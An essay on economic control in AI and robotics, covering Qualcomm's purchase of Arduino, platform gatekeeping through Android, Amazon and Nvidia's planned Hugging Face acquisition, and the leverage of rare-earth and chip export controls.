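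In October 2025 the American chipmaker Qualcomm announced that it would buy Arduino on undisclosed terms (SiliconANGLE, *Qualcomm acquires miniature computer maker Arduino*, 2025). The same day, Arduino launched the UNO Q, a board with a Qualcomm processor. It costs $45, compared with $27 for an earlier board in the same line (Geerling, *Qualcomm's buying Arduino*, 2025). In March 2026 Qualcomm announced another Arduino board built around its chips, for robots and generative AI (Qualcomm, 2026).

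Arduino had already published its designs, so Qualcomm didn't need to buy the company to get them. Qualcomm (2025) emphasised the millions of developers who would be able to use its processors. A student who learns on an Arduino board may later design a product around the same chip, so the purchase resembles Nvidia's planned acquisition of Hugging Face. Arduino's older boards also used other companies' chips, but those companies didn't own Arduino. As the owner, Qualcomm can now influence which processor the next board will use. Qualcomm's ownership doesn't stop anyone from copying the older boards, but an exact copy of the UNO Q would need a main processor bought from Qualcomm.

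### Where production went

Open designs let more people build, repair and learn from machines, but most of the manufacturing still went to companies that could produce in large volumes. Openness didn't necessarily cause this concentration. Taiwanese companies were building servers before Facebook published its designs, and there were few chip foundries before RISC-V existed. The 3D printer maker Prusa Research has published its designs for years, manufactured in Europe and survived, although it now has a small share of a market dominated by Chinese companies. The market leader, Bambu, sells closed machines.

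Strain-wave gears are the best evidence that opening a design can break up a concentrated industry. When the original patents expired, it was much as if the basic design had been published under an open licence, and prices fell sharply once Chinese companies had learned to make the gears.

Publishing the design of a humanoid robot's knee would probably have a similar effect if many companies could make its parts. McKinsey's account of roller screws suggests that they can't yet, because few companies can grind the threads. The design would most help those few companies and any car-parts maker willing to spend years learning how.

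## Platforms and delivery networks: who sets the terms of access

Qualcomm's purchase of Arduino gave it a place where millions of people start, so it can influence where they go next. Arduino is a *platform*, a product or service through which other parties reach each other on terms that its owner sets. A platform's owner can have power over open software without owning the code, just as the island's airport manager had power over the taxis without owning one.

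### How a gateway governs open software

Most platforms grow through *network effects*, meaning a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. Buyers want a phone with many apps, and developers write apps for phones that many people own.

Suppose a large app store reaches 90,000 customers and a small one reaches 10,000, and each customer would spend $10 on a developer's app. The large store charges a 30% fee and the small one charges nothing. The developer would earn $630,000 in the large store and $100,000 in the small one, so if it can use only one, it picks the large store. The small store then has fewer apps and starts to lose customers. But if the developer can sell through both at little extra cost, it earns $730,000, and customers lose nothing by choosing the small store. A dominant platform therefore gains a great deal from any rule that makes it costly for developers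 to also deal with a rival.

The owner of a platform or delivery network can set the terms of access in several ways even when the underlying software is free. It can choose the *default*, which is what people get if they do nothing. It can certify some products and not others. If it has one indispensable product, it can spread a second by *tying*, which means selling the first only to buyers who also take the second. It can also decide which products to carry and how to rank them. None of these methods depends on stopping people from copying code.

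### Android

Google has published the core of Android, its phone operating system, since 2008. Any manufacturer can change the code and sell phones that use it without Google's permission. But the Play Store, Maps, YouTube and the background services that many apps rely on belong to Google, which licenses them separately. Outside China, few people would buy a phone without them.

In July 2018 the European Commission, the EU's competition authority, fined Google €4.34 billion over the terms of those licences (*Antitrust*, 2018). Mondaq's *European Commission Slams Google With A Euro 4.3 Billion Fine* describes the three practices that the Commission objected to. Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser, a practice called tying. Google paid some large manufacturers and phone networks not to install rival search apps. And a manufacturer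 that wanted Google's apps could not sell any device running a *fork* of Android, a modified version that Google had not approved.

The last rule did the most to limit the value of the open code. Under Google's terms, a company that sold 50 models of phone and tried a fork on one of them would lose the Play Store on the other 49. Amazon had plenty of money and could use the code for free, but the Commission found that this rule had kept several large manufacturers from making devices with Fire OS, Amazon's fork of Android.

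The Commission's evidence on defaults compared Android devices, which came with Google's search app and browser, with Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. In 2016 Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android devices but less than 25% on Windows phones. Any preference for Microsoft among Windows phone buyers can hardly explain so wide a gap, since anyone could switch to Google in a minute.

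Google argued that its rules prevented *fragmentation*, in which apps stop working because each manufacturer's version of Android differs slightly. Fragmentation is a real problem for open software, but the Commission rejected it as a justification for these restrictions. The Commission did accept Google's right to run a reasonable and fair system for checking that its apps work on a device, according to Skadden's *EU Fines Google €4.34 billion for Alleged Abuse of Dominant Position* (2018). Google could therefore test the phones that carried its apps, but it could not use the apps to control what else a manufacturer sold.

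The EU's General Court largely agreed in September 2022. It cut the fine to €4.125 billion and, according to Statement's *EU Court Upholds Google's Android Antitrust Fine* (2026), annulled the part of the decision about revenue-sharing payments. Google appealed again. BusinessLIVE's *European court fines Google over €4bn for using Android system* (2022) quotes the company as saying that Android had "created more choice for everyone, not less". The EU's highest court dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026). PPC Land reports that the judges rejected all six of Google's grounds and the legal test it wanted them to apply.

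The final ruling came eight years after the decision. In late 2018, Google had begun to license search and Chrome separately from the Play Store in Europe, charge manufacturers for the store, and let them sell phones running Android forks alongside approved ones. No fork has since won a significant share of the European market. By 2018 the apps, developers and customers were already in the Play Store, and they stayed there under the new terms.

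Two other episodes help to separate the effect of the code from that of the store. Google's store does not operate in China, where Xiaomi, Oppo and others built large businesses on the open code with stores of their own. In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, and Google could no longer license its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei kept using the open code, but its phone sales collapsed outside China, where Google's was the only app store that mattered.

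Manufacturers still benefited from Android despite Google's control, because they got a modern operating system without paying for its development. In the terms of Boudreau's study of handheld computers, Google granted access to the platform but kept control of it. Open-weight developers have less control than Google because a language model needs no app store to be useful. But a company could still gain a position like Google's if most users relied on its site to find models or its cloud to run them.

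### Amazon's warehouses and the Prime label

A delivery network can be a gateway too, and part of its advantage is physical. Suppose a van and its driver cost $300 a day. A carrier delivering 100 parcels in one district pays $3 per parcel, while a carrier delivering 200 there pays $1.50. A smaller rival can use the same or better route-planning software and still have higher costs per parcel.

Amazon sells goods and lets other companies sell on its site. Those companies can send their stock to Amazon's warehouses and pay it to pack and deliver each order, a service called Fulfilment by Amazon, or they can do the work themselves or hire another company. Prime subscribers get fast delivery at no extra charge on goods that carry the Prime label. When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon also chooses the default offer, which goes into the basket when a shopper clicks the main button.

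In December 2021 the Italian competition authority fined Amazon about €1.13 billion after finding that it was dominant among online marketplaces in Italy and reserved important advantages for sellers who used its own delivery service. Only they could readily get the Prime label, which let them take part in events such as Black Friday and Prime Day. They were also more likely to be the seller chosen for the main purchase button on a product page. Amazon spared them the strict performance tests that could lead it to suspend other sellers' accounts.

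The authority thought this harmed two groups of competitors. Other delivery companies lost customers they might have won on price or quality. Rival marketplaces lost sellers, because a company that had already sent its stock to Amazon was unlikely to pay to keep a second stock elsewhere. This second effect is the same as in the example of the two app stores. Here, the cost of a duplicate warehouse makes it hard to sell on both marketplaces.

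Amazon could reply that shoppers trust the Prime label because Amazon controls the delivery behind it. The authority's remedy allowed for this by ordering Amazon to publish fair delivery standards and give the same benefits to any seller who met them, whichever carrier the seller used. The Commission accepted a similar arrangement for Android, in which the platform owner may set quality standards but must apply them evenly.

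Amazon appealed, and an administrative court in Rome upheld the finding but struck out a 50% increase that the authority had added to the fine, reducing it to about €752 million. The European Commission had already closed its own investigation in December 2022 by accepting Amazon's commitments to treat all sellers equally when choosing the offer behind the main button, and to let sellers with the Prime label choose their carrier. The Prime commitments last seven years.

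The American case is still undecided. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it in effect forces sellers to buy its delivery service to qualify for Prime. They say that Amazon once let many sellers qualify while arranging their own delivery, then closed that programme to newcomers because it was helping independent warehouses grow. They also accuse Amazon of hiding sellers' offers when the same goods cost less on another site. Amazon answers that its delivery service is optional and much cheaper than comparable ones, and that shoppers benefit.

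In 2024 the judge dismissed some of the states' claims but let the FTC's case proceed, and he later set the trial for February 2027. Amazon's $2.5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2025 resolved a separate case about how it signed people up for Prime. The FTC's claims about delivery in America are still allegations, whereas the Italian authority made findings that a court then reviewed.

If free, open robot software made an independent warehouse as efficient as one of Amazon's, sellers would have more good places to keep their stock. But a seller who left Amazon's warehouses could still lose the label, the main button and much of its trade, unless a regulator enforced equal terms. Cheaper warehouse work would therefore help small businesses much more in markets with such rules.

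### Kiva

Amazon also owns a company that once sold warehouse robots to its rivals. Kiva Systems, founded in Massachusetts in 2003, made squat machines that drove under a set of shelves, lifted it and carried it to a worker. Workers could pick items from one spot instead of walking miles between aisles. Kiva's customers included Staples, Walgreens and Gap. In March 2012 Amazon agreed to buy the company for $775 million.

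Amazon then kept Kiva's robots for its own use. Kiva stopped taking on outside customers, and existing customers could not count on getting more robots, or on support once their contracts ran out. A retailer that had designed a warehouse around the machines had to find a replacement or go back to having workers walk to the shelves. In Teece's terms, the customers had invested in assets specialized to Kiva, which a competitor now owned.

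Quiet Logistics, which packed online orders for clothing companies, was one of the businesses that had depended on Kiva. When it couldn't find a substitute it liked, it developed its own robot and spun off the work as Locus Robotics. Unlike Kiva's robots, which carry shelves, Locus's move among ordinary shelves and meet workers there, so a warehouse can add a few at a time without rebuilding the floor. Two former Kiva managers founded another competitor, 6 River Systems, in 2015, and the e-commerce company Shopify bought it four years later for $450 million. Geek+, founded in Beijing in 2015, made shelf-carrying robots much like Kiva's and sold them in many countries.

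Amazon permanently shut its rivals out of Kiva's robots, but within a few years they could buy warehouse robots from other makers. New makers could enter the market because the machines used ordinary motors, wheels and sensors, Kiva's engineers were free to leave, and its abandoned customers were ready to buy. None of the newcomers needed a factory as rare as TSMC's or a machine as rare as ASML's. If Kiva's robots had depended on a part with a single maker, and Amazon had bought that maker, its rivals could have been shut out for much longer.

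Amazon's refusal to sell may even have increased competition among robot makers. An independent Kiva, with its patents, early lead and famous customers, might have become the standard supplier to the industry and left little room for Locus. Nobody can test this, and some of the newcomers would probably have appeared anyway, because online shopping was growing fast.

Amazon benefited in either case. It had about 15,000 Kiva robots at work by the end of 2014, before most of the new robot makers had a product to sell, and it passed a million robots of all kinds in 2025. Retailers could eventually buy a substitute for the Kiva robot, but not for Amazon's customers, its Prime label or the density of its delivery routes, and Amazon still set the terms of access to those.

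### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Kiva's customers lost a supplier because a competitor bought it. Since September 2026, chipmakers that compete with Nvidia have faced a similar worry about Hugging Face, the main store of open models. On 3 September, Nvidia's chief executive announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) that Nvidia would buy the company for $12,930,300,000. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, and Nvidia is already the largest contributor.

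Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, started the talks with Nvidia, which had held a minority stake since 2023. He told CNBC that open-source AI "needed more resources, more scale, more visibility" (Hajdari, 2026, *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026) puts Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year, so Nvidia is paying about 86 times that. The income hardly matters to a company with profits as large as Nvidia's. Zeus Kerravala, the analyst who wrote the article, thinks Nvidia is buying trust and reach among developers, who usually choose a model before they choose a cloud or a chip.

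Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and support many clouds and many makers' accelerators. He added that Nvidia's own computing "will not be required" to build on the site or to deploy models through it. Nvidia repeated his other three pledges in its securities filing, but the one about its own computing appears only in his post, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks executives' promises. That makes the pledge weaker if Huang leaves, because a successor might feel less bound by it. He did leave as chief executive on 12 November, and returned on 1 December after the board reinstated him, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

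The pledge also rules out only the most direct form of control. Google never required anyone to use its search engine, but being the default was enough. Nvidia could keep the pledge and still offer free computing time only on its own chips, test new models on them first, or write better instructions for them than for AMD's. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that Nvidia will also learn which models and datasets are becoming popular. Rival chipmakers would find that information very useful in deciding what to support.

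Delangue answered such worries by saying, "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it". Kerravala considers the threat of a fork stronger than any promise, because Nvidia would lose the trust it is paying for if the site began to favour its chips. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told reporters that the free programs that run open models already work on every available accelerator.

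How much protection a fork gives depends on what people need to copy. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by the Italian software firm noze, examines this question. Hugging Face's free download library fetches models from the company's own site by default. Changing one setting can point it to a copy of the site elsewhere, so a company that prepares can leave easily. But a copy of the weight files alone omits the page that explains how to run the model, which in one recent case included instructions for Huawei's chips. It also omits the compressed versions that volunteers publish separately, which most people with home computers depend on.

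Copying the code is also much easier than moving 18 million users. Developers upload models where people look for them, and people look where the models are. A fork starts without the models or the users, and Amazon's Fire OS, a fork of Android, had the same problem with apps. Hugging Face's position is weaker than the Play Store's in one respect, because developers can easily put the same file on two sites. Alibaba already runs a large alternative, ModelScope, which Chinese developers use because they cannot easily reach Hugging Face. If Nvidia blatantly favoured its own chips, many developers would probably start uploading to both. They would react more slowly to subtler favouritism, such as better documentation for Nvidia's hardware.

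The history of GitHub, the site where most programmers share code, suggests that a large owner may keep a platform open. When Microsoft agreed to buy it for $7.5 billion in 2018, some users left in protest, but most stayed, and people could still use it with competitors' clouds and tools. However, Microsoft had rivals in code hosting, cloud computing and programming tools, and it did not supply most of the machines on which the code ran.

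Delangue also argues that the deal reduces concentration. He told reporters that power in AI now lies with the companies that sell access to closed models, and that backing an open alternative with Nvidia's money "allows for some healthy competition", according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. This could be true of the market for models but not of the market for chips. A richer Hugging Face would help people leave OpenAI or Anthropic, but it might do less to help them leave Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of both open and closed models.

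Nvidia has reason to keep the site neutral, since free models increase demand for its accelerators wherever people find the models. Huang said that open models already drive half of Nvidia's business. The site would keep growing if it stayed neutral but would shrink if it served only Nvidia's customers. The incentive to stay neutral is strongest while Nvidia outsells its competitors by so much that it has little to fear from them. If AMD or Google's own accelerators took many of its customers, Nvidia would have more to gain from favoring its remaining customers on the site.

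The Register, a technology news site, wants regulators to block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which it compared to a carmaker buying both the main distributor of fuel and the main school for mechanics. The merger is *vertical*, meaning that it joins companies at different stages of supply and removes no direct competitor. Regulators usually find such deals harder to stop, but Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of Arm two months after the FTC sued to block it in December 2021. Arm, however, licensed designs that Nvidia's rivals needed to make their chips, whereas AMD can make an accelerator without Hugging Face. noze expects that regulators would more typically ask for guarantees of equal access. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* likewise predicts that Nvidia's promise of neutrality will be central to the reviews.

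The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, Reuters reported on 28 October (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The department declined to comment on the deal. It is also continuing an investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are examining Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on many supercomputers, and whether Nvidia gives more chips to customers who also buy its networking equipment and Groq processors. That would be a form of tying, and while chips are scarce it could work without a written contract.

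*France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France's competition authority was close to finishing a separate investigation of Nvidia in July. As of 29 October, the US Justice Department had not announced a legal challenge to Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face or a *second request*, the demand for documents that opens an in-depth review (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). On 4 December, EconoTimes reported that Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it.

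## Control over supply: rare earths, chips and the power to refuse

Nvidia could use Hugging Face to steer customers towards its chips, but it still wants to sell to nearly all of them. The power to refuse to sell is cruder, and a supplier may have it without earning much. China exported about 58,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2024, worth roughly $3 billion, about what Nvidia now takes in every two or three days. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for many of these exports. By May shipments had fallen by about three-quarters from a year earlier, and manufacturers in the United States, Europe and Japan were halting production lines. The sceptics' fifth premise, that capturing the profit amounts to power, leaves out the power to refuse supply.

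### Who decides what a contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that no contract covers everything. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book and then finds it could sell more. If the contract doesn't mention another print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. They call this right to decide the *residual right of control* and define ownership as holding it.

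Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset as the power to exclude others from using it. They distinguish this power from the right to the asset's profits, though the same person often has both. A company can get a share of another's profits by contract, so it needs to own the other's assets only if it wants control over them.

Anyone who depends on an asset that someone else owns risks *hold-up*. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant next to a coal mine, with a long contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal but doesn't mention ash. Ten years later, the mine can supply coal that is cheaper to dig but leaves more ash, and demand a high price for the cleaner kind, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. A plant owner who foresees this may build at an equal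 distance from several mines, despite the extra transport, or buy the mine.

Fear of hold-up also discourages useful work. Hart and Moore imagine a chef who can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both the skipper and the customer. If all three split the gain equally, the chef gets 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef splits the gain with only the customer, gets 120 and learns it.

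The same arithmetic applies to a start-up that could spend 100 teaching robots to sort a hospital's laundry, a skill worth 240 to the hospital. If the start-up builds on a closed model and the hospital rents its robots from their only maker, the model's developer and the robot maker can each stop the work. The start-up and the hospital then split the 240 equally with them, and the start-up gets 60. If the model is open or the hospital owns its robots, but not both, the start-up gets 80, which is still less than it would spend. It gets 120 and does the work only if the model is open and the hospital owns the robots. A good contract could change these shares, but in this example opening the model gets the work done only if the robot maker can't also stop it.

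### When a government refuses

Hart's mine owner will supply cleaner coal for a price, but a government that blocks a sale may want a change of policy, or want a rival to stay weak, and may accept losses to get it. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how governments gain this power. Networks of trade and communication tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where many others already have. Companies build the hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over one can use it to collect information about everyone who uses it (the *panopticon effect*) or to cut others off (the *chokepoint effect*).

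The state also needs institutions that can order a cutoff. The United States and its European allies could together monitor SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment messages, and shut Iranian banks out of it. Farrell and Newman argue that on the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other countries.

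Farrell and Newman doubt that their theory applies to commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network. Magnets look like such a commodity, because scores of Chinese companies make them and compete on price. China's power over magnets fits better with an older idea that Farrell and Newman distinguish from their own, in which one country relies on another for a good it cannot get elsewhere. But a licensing system creates a hub that the market lacked, because all those companies must get permission from one ministry.

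### What the magnets do in a motor

A motor turns because the current in its coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against permanent magnets. Stronger magnets give more torque for the same current, so the motor can be smaller and lighter. This matters in a robot's arm, which has to lift its own joints. The strongest magnets on sale combine neodymium, a rare earth, with iron and boron. Iron supplies most of the magnetism and neodymium holds it in one direction.

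Heat weakens that hold, and above about 80°C an ordinary neodymium magnet can permanently lose part of its strength. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium, two much scarcer rare earths, lets the magnet withstand higher temperatures but makes it slightly weaker. Robots often need this protection because a joint holding a heavy load in place draws a large current and gets hot.

Analysts mostly estimate that a full-sized humanoid robot contains 2 to 4 kilograms of magnets, and a common figure for Tesla's Optimus is 3.5 kilograms. A million robots with 3.5 kilograms each would use 3,500 tonnes, less than 2% of the world's annual magnet production. If dysprosium makes up 2% of the magnets' weight, each robot contains about 70 grams of it. Even at the peak European price of May 2025, about $850 a kilogram, that dysprosium would cost roughly $60, compared with $46,000 for all the robot's parts.

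China's share of rare earth production rises at each stage from mine to magnet. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China mined about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% and made 94% of the strongest type of magnet. Refining is difficult because the elements are chemically so alike. A plant separates them by repeatedly mixing a solution of them with a solvent that takes up one slightly more readily than the next, which can take hundreds of tanks. Until April 2025 the main American mine sent much of its output to China for refining, so having a mine gave the United States little protection.

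### Beijing's licences since April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. It did not restrict neodymium. Customs figures show that magnet exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, the lowest since the start of the pandemic. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. After talks in June, Beijing approved licences faster, and by August monthly exports had passed 6,000 tonnes, higher than in August 2024.

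Beijing also learned from the licence applications which foreign companies depend on which parts. This is close to the panopticon effect. Officials asked applicants who would use the magnets and for what, and some European companies complained that they had to reveal details of their products and customers.

Elon Musk told investors in April 2025 that China's magnet rules were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus robots, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military uses. Tesla had hoped to build about 5,000 that year. They would have needed about 17.5 tonnes of magnets, less than half a percent of China's exports in a normal month, so the obstacle was permission rather than quantity. Tesla fell far short of its target, but it had also had trouble designing the robot's hands, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay was due to magnets.

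In October 2025 Beijing went much further. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists the five elements Beijing added, including holmium, a substitute for dysprosium in some magnets. The new rules also covered goods that foreign companies made abroad from Chinese rare earths, with a threshold for magnets as low as 0.1% of their value. The United States had long used the same method on chips, claiming authority over foreign products made with American technology.

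After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. Washington in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension, but only until 10 January, while the two governments negotiated a longer-lasting trade deal. The licence requirements of April 2025 stayed in force throughout, so a robot maker outside China still needs Beijing's approval for any Chinese magnet that contains dysprosium or terbium.

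Beijing treats other materials the same way. Its general 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, but its ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Short suspensions preserve most of a ban's power. Buyers can import again, but a company planning a factory can't count on supplies more than two months ahead.

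### Washington's controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines there. Nvidia responded to the first rules with weaker chips for the Chinese market, and Washington then restricted those too. Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, agreeing to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, in return for 25% of the proceeds.

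In January, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of H200 chips to China and Macau. To qualify, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a seller can't export more than half the computing power it ships to American customers, and the seller must list any users in China and certain other countries who would rent the chips remotely.

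AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a US official told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200. By then China was also restricting the trade by requiring import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. Their American licences were thought to allow up to 100,000 chips each, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, China's own chipmakers had taken over much of the home market. Beijing was acting like Hart's power plant, which pays more for transport to avoid depending on one mine.

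Nvidia has earned more from AI than any other company and wanted to make these H200 sales, but two governments that earn far less from chips decided whether it could. Its money probably bought some influence, since its chief executive had lobbied for the H200 decision. But Washington still made that decision, and took a quarter of the income in return for approval. On this evidence, earning the profit does not give a company the power to refuse supply, or even to sell.

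Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026, after Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. Officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Chinese companies may also have bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries while officials were not enforcing part of the rules, according to Quartz (2026).

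Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. That is enough to run more than 40 copies of Kimi K3 at 16 chips each. But DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 chips with the same score, about 2.7 times the limit. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies some room to serve a finished model from abroad, but little to train a large one.

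The same rule formally removed an export classification for model weights. The classification dated from January 2025 and had never covered published weights. The United States thus tightened its control over hardware while giving up its claim to control model weights.

### How far the chip rules limited open models

Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In a 2025 technical report, DeepSeek attributed gaps in a model's general knowledge partly to having used less computing in training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of its computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Moonshot paused subscriptions after launching K3, which is consistent with a similar shortage of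 computing power.

Yet K3 came close to the best American models nearly four years after the first controls. Amodei, who favours stricter controls, attributes part of such progress to distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. In the statement Anthropic published in July, he argues that distillation takes much less computing, and so lets Chinese laboratories partly evade the chip bans and come within a few months of the American frontier. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so his account is not neutral, but distillation does reduce the computing needed.

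The controls always had gaps, so K3's quality doesn't prove that they were useless. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rules and Washington didn't restrict until October 2023. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies have smuggled in, rented abroad or bought through subsidiaries, or what their laboratories would have built with unlimited chips. The evidence suggests that the controls have limited how many customers Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run more than the quality of their best models. A developer short of chips has an added reason to publish its weights, because other companies can then serve the users it can't.

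### The next robot and the last one

Cutting off the supply of magnets stops new robots from being built, but existing robots keep working. Suppose a factory has 500 robots that each last five years, and it replaces 100 a year. If supplies stop, it still has 400 robots after one year and 300 after two. The threat grows slowly for a user with a stable fleet, but much faster for a manufacturer, which has nothing to sell once its stock of parts runs out. The same is true of accelerators. BIS (2026) told data-centre operators in guidance of 31 May that they need not stop using or servicing the chips they already had, if they were otherwise following the rules.

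Remote connections change this because they let a supplier reach equipment after selling it. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, and the thieves found that somebody had locked it remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the extreme ultraviolet machines it had sold to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. In 2025 security researchers found an undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog that could have let an outsider with the right key log in. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch, but senators want the Commerce Department to track where chips go.

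| What the user depends on | Who can refuse | What happens to users who already have it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | China's government | Robots keep working, but spare motors may run out |
| Accelerators they own | Mainly the US government | Machines keep running, but the user can't expand |
| Rented accelerators | The cloud company and governments with authority over it or its chips | Service can stop within days |
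| A robot that takes remote updates | Its maker, or anyone who breaks into the update system | It may stop working at once |
| A closed model | Its developer and the developer's government | Everyone can lose it at once |
| Published weights on their own disk | Nobody | Nothing |

Governments can also restrict equipment that somebody already owns. Grossman and Hart define ownership of a machine as all the rights over it that the owner hasn't given away and a government hasn't taken by force. The November chip rule takes one of those rights by covering chips already abroad if a later transfer puts them to the restricted use. A data centre that already served Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise, BIS says, it "may face future export restrictions". Washington would use the refusal of new chips to control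 the use of old ones. This works much better on an operator that needs to keep buying chips than on one that doesn't.

When a developer releases a model openly, it gives up the right to exclude people from it, and governments lose the power to act through the developer as Washington did with Fable 5. But a robot's maker can still lock the closed firmware in the robot's joints. Beijing also keeps its control over magnets, and that control may grow because free control software would create more robot makers who need them.

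Openness weakens control over chips a little, because a company that holds a model's weights can move them to another maker's hardware. Some recent Chinese models come with instructions for Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. A hospital that lost access to American accelerators could therefore run the same model on Chinese ones after some engineering work. A hospital that uses Claude would have to wait for Anthropic to offer it on different machines. But BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules, so the hospital switching to Chinese chips might still need Washington's permission.

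## How long a physical bottleneck lasts

A government that refuses to sell chips or magnets hurts its customers only while they have no other supplier. The sceptics' third premise is that few parties own the physical parts. This is true today, but Christian Catalini, an economist at MIT, expects it to become less true.

In an essay responding to Baker and Amodei's exchange, Catalini accepts much of the sceptical case. Competitors can easily learn from an AI model, so he expects value to go to whoever owns the scarce things needed to use one, most obviously chips and computing infrastructure. He concedes that shortages may increase concentration for a while, but argues that these bottlenecks are "physical, visible, and investable", so high prices attract new capacity even if it takes time to build. He also doesn't expect income to stay with chipmakers for good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*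 (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that as AI makes work cheap, income will move to whoever can check the work and accept liability for it.

Catalini's main historical example is the American railways. Investors built too many, and the Panic of 1893 pushed more than 100 railway companies into receivership, but the tracks remained and farmers, manufacturers and shops prospered by using them. He cites estimates that railways in 1890 earned their owners 3.5% a year and returned 48% to society.

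Standard Oil is a less comforting case from the same history. Catalini describes how it beat the Pennsylvania Railroad and soon collected 20 cents from it on every barrel, even when the oil belonged to Standard's rivals. Anyone with money could see an oil refinery and build another, yet Standard had about 90% of American refining around 1880 and still had nearly two-thirds when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. New refiners took thirty years to reduce its share by that much.

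### Why rivals arrive late

New capacity is slow to build, so a shortage may end before a plant built in response to it opens. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Rare-earth plants can be quicker, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) warns that few companies outside China make the equipment they need and that some of it takes years to arrive.

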